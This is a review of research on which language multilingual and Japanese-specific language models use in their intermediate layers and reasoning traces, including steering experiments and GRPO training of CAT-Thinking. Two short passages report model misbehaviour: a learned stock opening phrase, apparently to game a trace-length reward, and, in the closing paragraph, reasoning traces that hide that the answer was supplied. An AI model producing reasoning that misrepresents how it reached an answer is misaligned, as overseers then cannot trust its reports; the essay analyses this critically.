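KLⱼ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the decoded probabilities at layers j and j + 1, measures how much the prediction changes between those layers. The weight wⱼ is the sum of language v's probabilities at the two layers. The score is therefore an average size of change, weighted most heavily at layers where v was probable but was not the most probable language. A lower score means more consistency. Ozaki and colleagues take the lowest score among the languages as the model's consistency score and call the language that has it the latent language.

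The formula can produce odd results. In this invented example with six layers, English has a probability of 0.9 and Japanese 0.1 everywhere except at layer 4, where English has 0.4 and Japanese 0.6:

| Step | KL | Leading language afterwards | Weight for English | Weight for Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.05 | English | not counted | 0.2 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.05 | English | not counted | 0.2 |
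| 3 to 4 | 0.40 | Japanese | 1.3 | not counted |
| 4 to 5 | 0.40 | English | not counted | 0.7 |
| 5 to 6 | 0.05 | English | not counted | 0.2 |

Only one step counts for English, which gives it a score of 0.40. The Japanese score is 0.31 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.24. Japanese would therefore count as the latent language under this method, although English leads in five of the six layers. If English led in all six, its score would be zero divided by zero. The score measures how abruptly the predictions change and does not reliably show which language is dominant.

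The researchers tried to disturb the models by putting filler text in Japanese, English or Chinese before the questions. The filler took up 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the longest input each model accepts. The questions asked for translations of single words or for facts about countries, such as a capital city. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and the researchers kept 2,000 for each setting, all with single-token answers that GPT-4o could reproduce.

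The three models were small, with 1.8 billion parameters for LLM-jp-3, 1.5 billion for Qwen2.5 and 1 billion for Gemma3. If consistency helps, a higher score should go with lower accuracy, which means a negative correlation. These are some of the results for the questions about countries:

| Model | Question | Filler | Accuracy at 20% and 100% filler | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-3 | Japanese | Japanese | 0.27, 0.24 | −0.82 |
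| LLM-jp-3 | English | English | 0.22, 0.17 | −0.97 |
| LLM-jp-3 | English | Chinese | 0.10, 0.12 | −0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 | English | Japanese | 0.31, 0.27 | −0.94 |
| Gemma3 | English | English | 0.29, 0.12 | +0.98 |
| Gemma3 | Japanese | English | 0.00, 0.00 | +0.90 |

Ozaki and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't always need a consistent latent language to perform well, because it can adapt to the target language near the final layers. The correlations vary too much to support their original hypothesis, but they are also too fragile to support much else.

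Each correlation is calculated from five points, one for each amount of filler. With five independent points, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.88 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level, so −0.82 is not significant. The +0.98 for Gemma3 is significant, but all five of its consistency scores round to 0.02, so accuracy more than halved while the score hardly changed. Longer filler could also affect accuracy and the score separately, and the two would then be correlated even if neither influenced the other.

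In several settings the models got almost nothing right. Qwen2.5 scored 0.00 on Japanese questions with every amount of filler, so no correlation can be calculated. Gemma3's correlation of +0.90 on Japanese questions comes from accuracies between 0.00 and 0.01.

The filler described the history and culture of Japan, the United States or China and told the model to behave like someone from there, so it could also supply some of the answers or change them in ways unrelated to consistency. The amount of filler differs between models, since 100% means about 3,900 tokens for LLM-jp-3 and 32,600 for the other two.

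Finally, the language identifier had to classify single tokens. Ozaki and colleagues left out translation between Japanese and Chinese because they could not clearly tell which of the two languages a token belonged to, but the same ambiguity affects kanji in the intermediate layers on every task. When LLM-jp-3 translated from Japanese into English after English filler, the reported latent language changed from English to Chinese to Japanese as the filler got longer. Unreliable labels seem a more likely explanation than a Japanese model briefly working in Chinese.

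In their translation experiments, Bafna and colleagues located the layer at which the model switches from correct answers in other languages to answers in the target language. They found no correlation between this layer and final accuracy across the language pairs. Switching early therefore doesn't seem to be an advantage in itself, at least for translating single words.

### Leaning on English can help

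Developers of national-language models might hope that a native latent language makes answers better. Lim and colleagues found signs of the opposite in Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. They gave the models multiple-choice questions in up to 122 languages and used their length-corrected score to compare two versions of the answers at each layer:

log ratio = log [ P(answers in the prompt's language) ÷ P(answers in English) ]

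A positive value means that the prompt's language leads. For each language, they also measured consistency, which is how similarly the model ranks the answer options in that language and in the others. They then correlated the two across languages. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5:

| Model | Reading comprehension | Exam questions | Everyday reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
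| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

When a language led English by a wider margin, the model's answers in that language usually agreed less with its answers in other languages and were often less accurate. Lim and colleagues attribute this to separate subspaces, which are regions of the hidden states specific to one language. If a model learned a fact in English but processes a Swahili question in a Swahili subspace, it may fail to retrieve the fact.

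Larger models, however, favoured the prompt's language more strongly than smaller ones and were also more accurate, so native-language processing can't always be harmful. Gemma 2 27B favoured the prompt's language from layer 22 onwards. Lim and colleagues suggest that larger models have enough capacity to store and retrieve knowledge in each language independently. But these models gained little in consistency for their size, as one would expect if the knowledge stayed separate.

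Languages also differ in script and in the amount of training text, so the correlations alone can't establish a cause. The researchers therefore steered the models towards English. For each language, they used 50 questions and their English versions to make a vector that points from that language to English.

Adding this vector to the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B made the model more accurate and brought its answers closer to its English ones. Scaling the vector to two to three times its original length worked best. Subtracting it, which pushes the model further into the prompt's language, clearly reduced accuracy. In reading comprehension, the largest gains were in Latin-script languages where the models had done badly.

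Larger models gained less from steering. In Qwen2.5 32B, steering could make answers more consistent with English on two of the three tests, but doing so lowered accuracy. Lim and colleagues think these models may have little room to improve, or that adding a single vector is too crude for their more complex hidden states.

This suggests more strongly than a correlation would that the language the middle layers lean toward affects answers, at least in small models. But the benefit could come from more accurate hidden states rather than from English itself, as with the English vectors that Schut and colleagues tested.

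The results also depend heavily on the choice of questions. All three tests use parallel questions with the same correct answer in every language, so agreement with English usually counts as success, whereas on the questions about "our country" it is a mistake. Lim and colleagues warn that using English-centred methods beyond reasoning tasks could reinforce cultural bias. A Japanese latent language might therefore help with a question about school terms but not with arithmetic, and it might even make arithmetic harder. Any such harm should be smaller in LLM-jp than in Gemma or Qwen, because LLM-jp was trained on roughly as much Japanese as English, but nobody seems to have repeated the steering experiment on it.

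### Test scores before and after Japanese training

Researchers can also compare models' answers without looking at hidden states. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) compares four models with continued pretraining in Japanese to the models they came from. One is a newer Swallow model based on Llama 3.1. The others, bakeneko, ABEJA and ELYZA, are based on 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

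They used two kinds of Japanese tests. The language-neutral ones are translations of English school mathematics problems and of exam questions in many subjects. The cultural ones are two sets of general questions, NIILC and JAQKET, and the parts of an exam collection that deal with Japanese culture. These are the average scores, before and after the training:

| Base model | Japanese version | Two neutral tests | Three cultural tests |
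|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Swallow | 41.0 → 48.1 | 43.3 → 69.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | bakeneko | 66.7 → 74.5 | 56.0 → 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | ABEJA | 68.6 → 45.5 | 53.7 → 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | ELYZA | 68.6 → 66.1 | 53.7 → 61.7 |

Three of the four models improved clearly on the cultural tests. Swallow's JAQKET score, for example, rose from 27.5 to 65.5. On the neutral tests, some scores rose and others fell, and two of the larger changes may have little to do with learning Japanese. Bakeneko's gains may come partly from instruction tuning, which its base model did not receive, and its English exam score also rose by almost 11 points. ABEJA fell from 76.0 to 32.8 on the Japanese mathematics problems but scored 90.8 on the English versions, so it could still do the arithmetic.

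Takase and Honda then compared scores with training compute, measured as the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. They included other sizes of Qwen2.5 and two families trained on large amounts of Japanese from the start, LLM-jp-3.1 and Sarashina2.2. Neutral scores rose with the logarithm of total compute, whatever the language of the text. Cultural scores rose with the logarithm of the compute used on Japanese text. The continued-pretraining models lay near the same line as the others, so starting from an English-centric model did not reduce the compute needed to learn about Japan.

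The trends are rough, since the two lines explain 60% and 57% of the variation in scores and the Japanese share of the training text is an estimate. Takase and Honda estimated that share by having each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt and counting the texts in each language. Llama-2 is one of the few models with published figures, and this method ranked its languages in much the same order.

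Individual models still differ widely. Sarashina2.2, with 3 billion parameters, averages 67.4 on the cultural tests, while Qwen2.5-32B, more than ten times its size, averages 56.0. On the neutral tests, Qwen2.5-32B leads by 66.7 to 45.3. General abilities such as arithmetic seem to carry over from text in other languages, but much of the knowledge about Japan needed for the cultural tests does not.

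This pattern can be explained without assuming a latent language. A model trained on more Japanese text has seen more facts about Japan, which could explain most of the cultural gains and part of the difference between Llama-2 and the Japanese models on the "our country" questions. To show that the latent language has its own effect, one would need two models that were trained on the same text but differed in how much Japanese appeared in their middle layers. Training them on the text in a different order might produce that difference. If the model with more Japanese in its middle layers then did better on the cultural tests, knowledge alone would not be enough to explain the result.

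## Does a Japanese-specific model reason in Japanese?

A Japanese-specific model reasons only partly in Japanese unless its developers train it to use Japanese throughout. Qwen-3-Swallow-8B, one such model, writes out its reasoning before it answers. These reasoning traces contain hardly any Japanese when the question is in English. Most contain some when the question is in Japanese, but perhaps often just as quotations. Further training can make the written reasoning entirely Japanese, though the answers become somewhat less accurate. It is much less clear whether such training also changes the latent language.

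Most of the evidence comes from Jinnai, of the Japanese company CyberAgent. The Swallow model he studied is newer than the one Zhong and colleagues examined and builds on Alibaba's Qwen3 instead of Llama-2. He did not test a balanced bilingual model such as LLM-jp.

### How often do the traces contain Japanese?

Jinnai counted a trace as Japanese if it contained at least one hiragana character. He compared Swallow with Qwen-3-8B, Alibaba's own reasoning model of the same size, and with CAT-Thinking, which he trained from Swallow to reason in Japanese. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, PolyMath contains math problems, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks.

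| Test | Qwen-3-8B | Swallow | CAT-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, English | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| PolyMath, English | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| HumanEval, English | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| GPQA, Japanese | 34% | 73% | 100% |
| PolyMath, Japanese | 33% | 53% | 100% |
| HumanEval, Japanese | 43% | 61% | 100% |

Swallow uses Japanese more often than Qwen-3-8B, but Jinnai's test counts a trace as Japanese if it contains a single hiragana character. An English trace can pass by quoting a few words of a Japanese question, which some models do habitually. In *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*, Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2025) studied s1, a family of Qwen2.5 models with extra training on 1,000 English reasoning examples. Asked in Japanese how many rolls of fibre a robe needs, the model quotes 白色の繊維をその半分用いる, explains it as "white fibers the half amount" and does the sum in English.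 Jinnai's test would count that trace as Japanese, although at least 92.5% of the sentences in s1's traces were purely English.

The 73% for Swallow is therefore an upper limit on how often it reasons in Japanese. The figure is very unlikely to be too low, because ordinary Japanese sentences need hiragana for particles and verb endings.

Another of Jinnai's measurements suggests that the true figure is much lower. He applied the logit lens to the first token of each trace, and at the last layer the lens gives the model's normal output. Swallow's preference for non-English tokens at that layer was between 0.00 and 0.16 on all four tests, including Japanese GPQA. Most of its traces must therefore have started in English, unless the first token was often something like a line break. Some may have switched to Japanese later, while others may only have quoted the question. Measuring the share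 of Japanese text outside quotations would show which was more common.

The 25% on the English version of HumanEval also needs some caution, because in the example prompt that Jinnai published, a Japanese instruction follows the English function description.

CAT-Thinking's 100% is more secure, because the example traces are in Japanese from beginning to end.

### How Jinnai trained CAT-Thinking

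The training had three stages:

1. **Supervised start.** Jinnai trained Swallow on mathematics and coding problems with worked reasoning, which he had machine-translated from English into Japanese. He stopped early so that the model would pick up the format and the language without merely imitating translated English.
2. **GRPO with a lenient reward.** The model earned partial credit for using the right format, for reasoning in Japanese and for answering correctly.
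3. **GRPO with a strict reward.** The model earned the reward only for a correct answer in exactly the required format.

GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model write several answers to the same question and gives each one a reward. It then makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and answers with below-average rewards less probable. *Think Natively* (2025), which also uses GRPO to control the language of reasoning, gives the score for answer i as:

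Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Here rᵢ is the reward for that answer. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. This happened in 58% of Jinnai's batches on average without the supervised start, but the share stayed below 7% with it. The lenient reward also helped, because a small model at first fails the strict test almost every time, which would often give a whole group the same reward.

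Within a few hundred GRPO steps, all of the Swallow-based model's traces were in Japanese. Jinnai then trained Qwen-3-8B with the supervised start and the lenient stage. After 4,000 steps, 6 of 192 traces (3.1%) contained Japanese, and the count was the same after 15,000 steps. These traces came from tasks that explicitly asked for Japanese output. The figure is lower than the 34% on Japanese GPQA, probably because most of the training instructions were in English.

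### Is Japanese continued pretraining necessary?

Jinnai concludes that a model needs both continued pretraining in Japanese and a reward for Japanese reasoning. He argues that without the pretraining, the model produces no Japanese reasoning for the reward to reinforce.

The GRPO formula shows how this can happen. If all the answers in a group are in English, none gets the reward for Japanese, and the language part of the reward has no effect. Jinnai used groups of four in the lenient stage. If a model wrote a Japanese trace 1% of the time, only about 4% of the groups would contain one. So Qwen-3-8B might be able to reason in Japanese, but training might still never teach it to do so because it so rarely writes a Japanese trace.

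Yong and colleagues' results suggest that related models can reason in Japanese. They began s1's reasoning with a phrase such as "Okay, let me try to figure this out" in the target language, and added instructions in that language. In the 14-billion-parameter version, an average of 99.9% of the tokens were then in the target language across seven well-resourced languages, including Japanese. This model had no continued pretraining in Japanese. Starting some of Qwen-3-8B's traces with a Japanese phrase during GRPO might therefore have been enough to produce Japanese reasoning that the reward could reinforce.

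*GRPO Beyond English* (2026) gives more direct evidence that Japanese continued pretraining isn't necessary in general. It trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which has neither Swallow's Japanese pretraining nor Alibaba's later reasoning training, on Japanese prompts. The share of the model's output in Japanese rose from 49.5% to 96.4%, even though the reward in this run favoured English. Because the prompts were Japanese, the result doesn't show that the model would also reason in Japanese about an English question, as CAT-Thinking does.

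Jinnai's own comparison doesn't isolate the pretraining either. According to the Swallow team's *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter Swallow starts from Qwen3 8B Base, and not from the finished Qwen-3-8B with which Jinnai compares it:

| | Qwen-3-8B | Qwen-3-Swallow-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Qwen3 8B Base | Qwen3 8B Base |
| Continued pretraining | none | 200 billion tokens, nearly half of them Japanese web text |
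| Instruction and reasoning training | by Alibaba | by the Swallow team |

Alibaba's training may have given Qwen-3-8B a strong tendency to reason in English, which a few thousand GRPO steps could not remove. The Swallow team's training may have left a weaker tendency. The team also included worked reasoning examples in the continued pretraining, some synthesised in Japanese, so even this stage taught reasoning as well as Japanese. Japanese text alone was apparently not enough for good reasoning, since the team held back an earlier version that failed to reason at length when prompted in Japanese.

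Jinnai chose the final version of Swallow because it had the lowest loss, or prediction error, on the translated reasoning traces. But the traces came from a dataset that the Swallow team had already used in two stages of training, so the low loss could partly result from that training. It is also uncertain which version he used, because the model card for CyberAgent's *CAT-Thinking* lists the base as the version that had gone through continued pretraining but not the later instruction and reasoning stages.

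Running the same recipe on Qwen3 8B Base would help separate these influences. A better control would be a version of Swallow trained without the additional Japanese text but with the same later training. For now, the results support the weaker conclusion that Swallow's training as a whole made Japanese reasoning much easier to teach. Jinnai lists the single training recipe and the small number of variations as limitations.

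### What does Japanese reasoning cost?

On most English benchmarks, CAT-Thinking scored about as well as Swallow and Qwen-3-8B. It fell behind on the Japanese versions of GPQA and PolyMath, even though it reasons in Japanese. Jinnai attributes this to the training data, which mostly paired English problems with Japanese reasoning because few mathematics and coding problems exist in Japanese.

The test conditions may hide some of the accuracy lost by reasoning in Japanese. Jinnai limited every model to 4,096 tokens per response, about the length he had trained CAT-Thinking to stay within, but Qwen-3-8B tends to write much more. On one biology question that both answered correctly, Qwen-3-8B's trace had 11,963 characters and CAT-Thinking's had 1,646. At roughly four characters per token, the English trace would take up about 3,000 tokens, so Qwen-3-8B could easily have reached the limit on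 harder questions. With a higher limit, the English scores might rise more than the Japanese ones.

CAT-Thinking also did worse than Swallow on three tests of social and cultural judgement:

| Test | CAT-Thinking | Swallow | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese everyday morality (JCM) | 86.7 | 88.3 | 70.8 |
| English-speaking countries' morality, translated into Japanese | 72.2 | 75.9 | 72.9 |
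| Cultural bias (Jubaku) | 85.8 | 97.9 | 92.9 |

The loss on JCM is small, about 64 of its 3,992 situations, while the loss on Jubaku is substantial. Scores fell on both morality tests, one Japanese and one from the United States, Canada and Britain, so Jinnai suspects a general decline in social judgement. CAT-Thinking's training consisted mainly of mathematics, coding and logic, and may have erased some of Swallow's knowledge. One could check this by giving Swallow the same additional training with English traces. If its scores fell just as much, the language of the reasoning would not explain the decline.

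On JCM, CAT-Thinking is still almost 16 points ahead of Qwen-3-8B, so it kept most of Swallow's advantage. The Swallow team compared its model after each stage of training and found that knowledge about Japan improved during continued pretraining and changed little afterward. What a model has learned about Japan seems to matter more for such questions than the language it reasons in. This also fits Takase and Honda's finding on cultural scores and Japanese training text.

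Japanese reasoning was not a disadvantage on every task. Jinnai trained a second model, CAT-Paws, to use software tools over several turns. In a Japanese-language simulation of customer service at a telephone company, it completed 19.6% of the tasks, compared with 16.8% for Qwen-3-8B. However, the scores are averages over only three trials, and CAT-Paws did worse than CAT-Thinking on the ordinary benchmarks.

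### Is the cost peculiar to Japanese?

Reasoning in the language of the question is usually a little worse than reasoning in English, and Japanese is not an extreme case. Yong and colleagues forced the 14-billion-parameter s1 model to reason in various languages about 250 school mathematics problems. These are some of the percentages it answered correctly:

| Language of the question | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in the question's language | Difference |
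|---|---|---|---|
| French | 88.4 | 88.0 | −0.4 |
| Chinese | 89.6 | 89.2 | −0.4 |
| German | 90.4 | 89.2 | −1.2 |
| Japanese | 83.6 | 82.0 | −1.6 |
| Thai | 89.2 | 86.4 | −2.8 |
| Bengali | 86.8 | 79.2 | −7.6 |
| Swahili | 59.6 | 44.4 | −15.2 |

For Japanese, the difference is four problems. The model did best on Japanese questions when it reasoned in French or Thai, scoring 85.6%, so small gaps in this table mean little. Only the languages with less training text show a clear drop in score.

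Jinnai cites Gurgurov and colleagues, who trained models to reason in German, French, Italian and Spanish with little loss, but he doubts that the loss would be as small for languages less like English. The s1 results don't show that distance from English alone lowers performance much, since Chinese did as well as French. However, those results come from easy problems, and difficulty affects how well models do.

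In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) compared the two ways of reasoning on the same school problems and on GPQA, and found that English had a much larger advantage on GPQA. They tested GPQA in Danish and five Indian languages, but not in Japanese. The gap was smallest for Danish, the best-resourced of the six. Most models have more training text in Japanese than in Danish, so one would expect reasoning in Japanese to do moderately worse than reasoning in English on hard questions, which is roughly what Jinnai found.

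Model size also matters. In *Language Matters* (2025), Tam, Wu and colleagues report that scores were 26.8% higher with English reasoning than with native-language reasoning for an 8-billion-parameter model, but only 5.4% higher for a 32-billion-parameter one. CAT-Thinking has 8 billion parameters, so a larger model trained the same way might lose less.

The problem extends beyond mathematics and science. *MET* (2026) found that forcing Qwen3-4B to reason in the user's language lowered its performance on moral questions by 2.17 points on average. Yong and colleagues tried the same on culture-specific questions and saw small, inconsistent gains at best.

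Reasoning in English can also cause errors, because the model can misread the question. In an example from Saji and colleagues, a Hindi problem says that a man sends two letters to each of his pen pals. When the model reasoned in English, it took this as two letters in total and got the answer wrong, but it answered correctly when it reasoned in Hindi. Saji and colleagues attribute about 30% of the wrong answers on school problems in well-resourced languages to such mistakes, and 77% in poorly resourced ones. These percentages are rough, because another language model classified the errors, and its labels matched those of human annotators in 77% of the cases they checked. They still suggest that a model that reasons equally well in both languages would do better to reason in the language of the question.

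### Do the intermediate layers change too?

Jinnai also compared the three models layer by layer, using his logit-lens readings of the first token. He measured the preference for non-English tokens over English ones on 50 questions per test (30 for AIME, a mathematics competition). Qwen-3-8B shifted towards English at an earlier layer than the other two. CAT-Thinking and Swallow were similar until the last few layers, where only Swallow shifted to English.

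The table shows CAT-Thinking's preference for non-English tokens minus Swallow's:

| Test | Middle layers (40–70% of depth) | Last six layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, English | −0.10 | +0.44 |
| GPQA, Japanese | −0.05 | +0.57 |
| AIME 2026 | +0.02 | +0.34 |
| HumanEval | +0.03 | +0.55 |

From these numbers, the training seems to have mainly changed the final choice of language. That would fit the *LinguaMap* experiment, in which training only the last layers of a larger Qwen-3 model switched its output to Japanese. Jinnai, however, argues that the change is more than a surface effect. When he inspected the decoded tokens by hand, those from CAT-Thinking seemed mostly Japanese even in early layers, while many of those from Swallow and Qwen-3-8B were Chinese.

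His measure could not have detected such a difference because it only separated English from non-English tokens. A shift from Chinese to Japanese in the middle layers would not change the curves. The hand inspection could be right, but confirming it would require a count over many questions, using words that differ between the two languages.

Applying the lens at the first token is a more serious weakness. CAT-Thinking opens 84.8% of its traces, and 99.6% of those on GPQA, with some version of the odd question 済みの問題を解くことは許可されていますか, roughly "Am I permitted to solve a finished problem?" Jinnai suspects that the model learned the phrase as an easy way to reach the minimum trace length of ten tokens in the lenient stage, although CyberAgent's model card says that the phrase appeared in the second GRPO stage, when the reward was strict. In either case, the lens mostly captured the model when it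 was about to produce a memorised opening and had not yet begun to work on the problem.

The phrase can't explain the whole late shift, since it opened only 31% of the HumanEval traces and the gap in the last six layers was just as large there. But even without the phrase, the first token would be a poor place to look for the language of reasoning, because a model has to choose a language at that point whatever it does afterwards.

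A better comparison would run the same Japanese reasoning text through Swallow and CAT-Thinking and decode the layers at many positions, for example just before a noun that is written differently in Japanese and Chinese. If the middle layers of both models decoded to the same language, teaching CAT-Thinking to write its reasoning in Japanese would have changed little beyond its output. If CAT-Thinking's middle layers decoded to Japanese more often than Swallow's, the training would also have changed its latent language.

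Even a fully Japanese trace may not show how the model reached its answer. To create training examples for CAT-Paws, Jinnai put the correct answer in the model's instructions and had it write out the reasoning. The model produced Japanese traces that appeared to work towards the answer and did not mention that the answer had been supplied. A Japanese speaker can check whether the steps are sound, but not whether the model relied on them.
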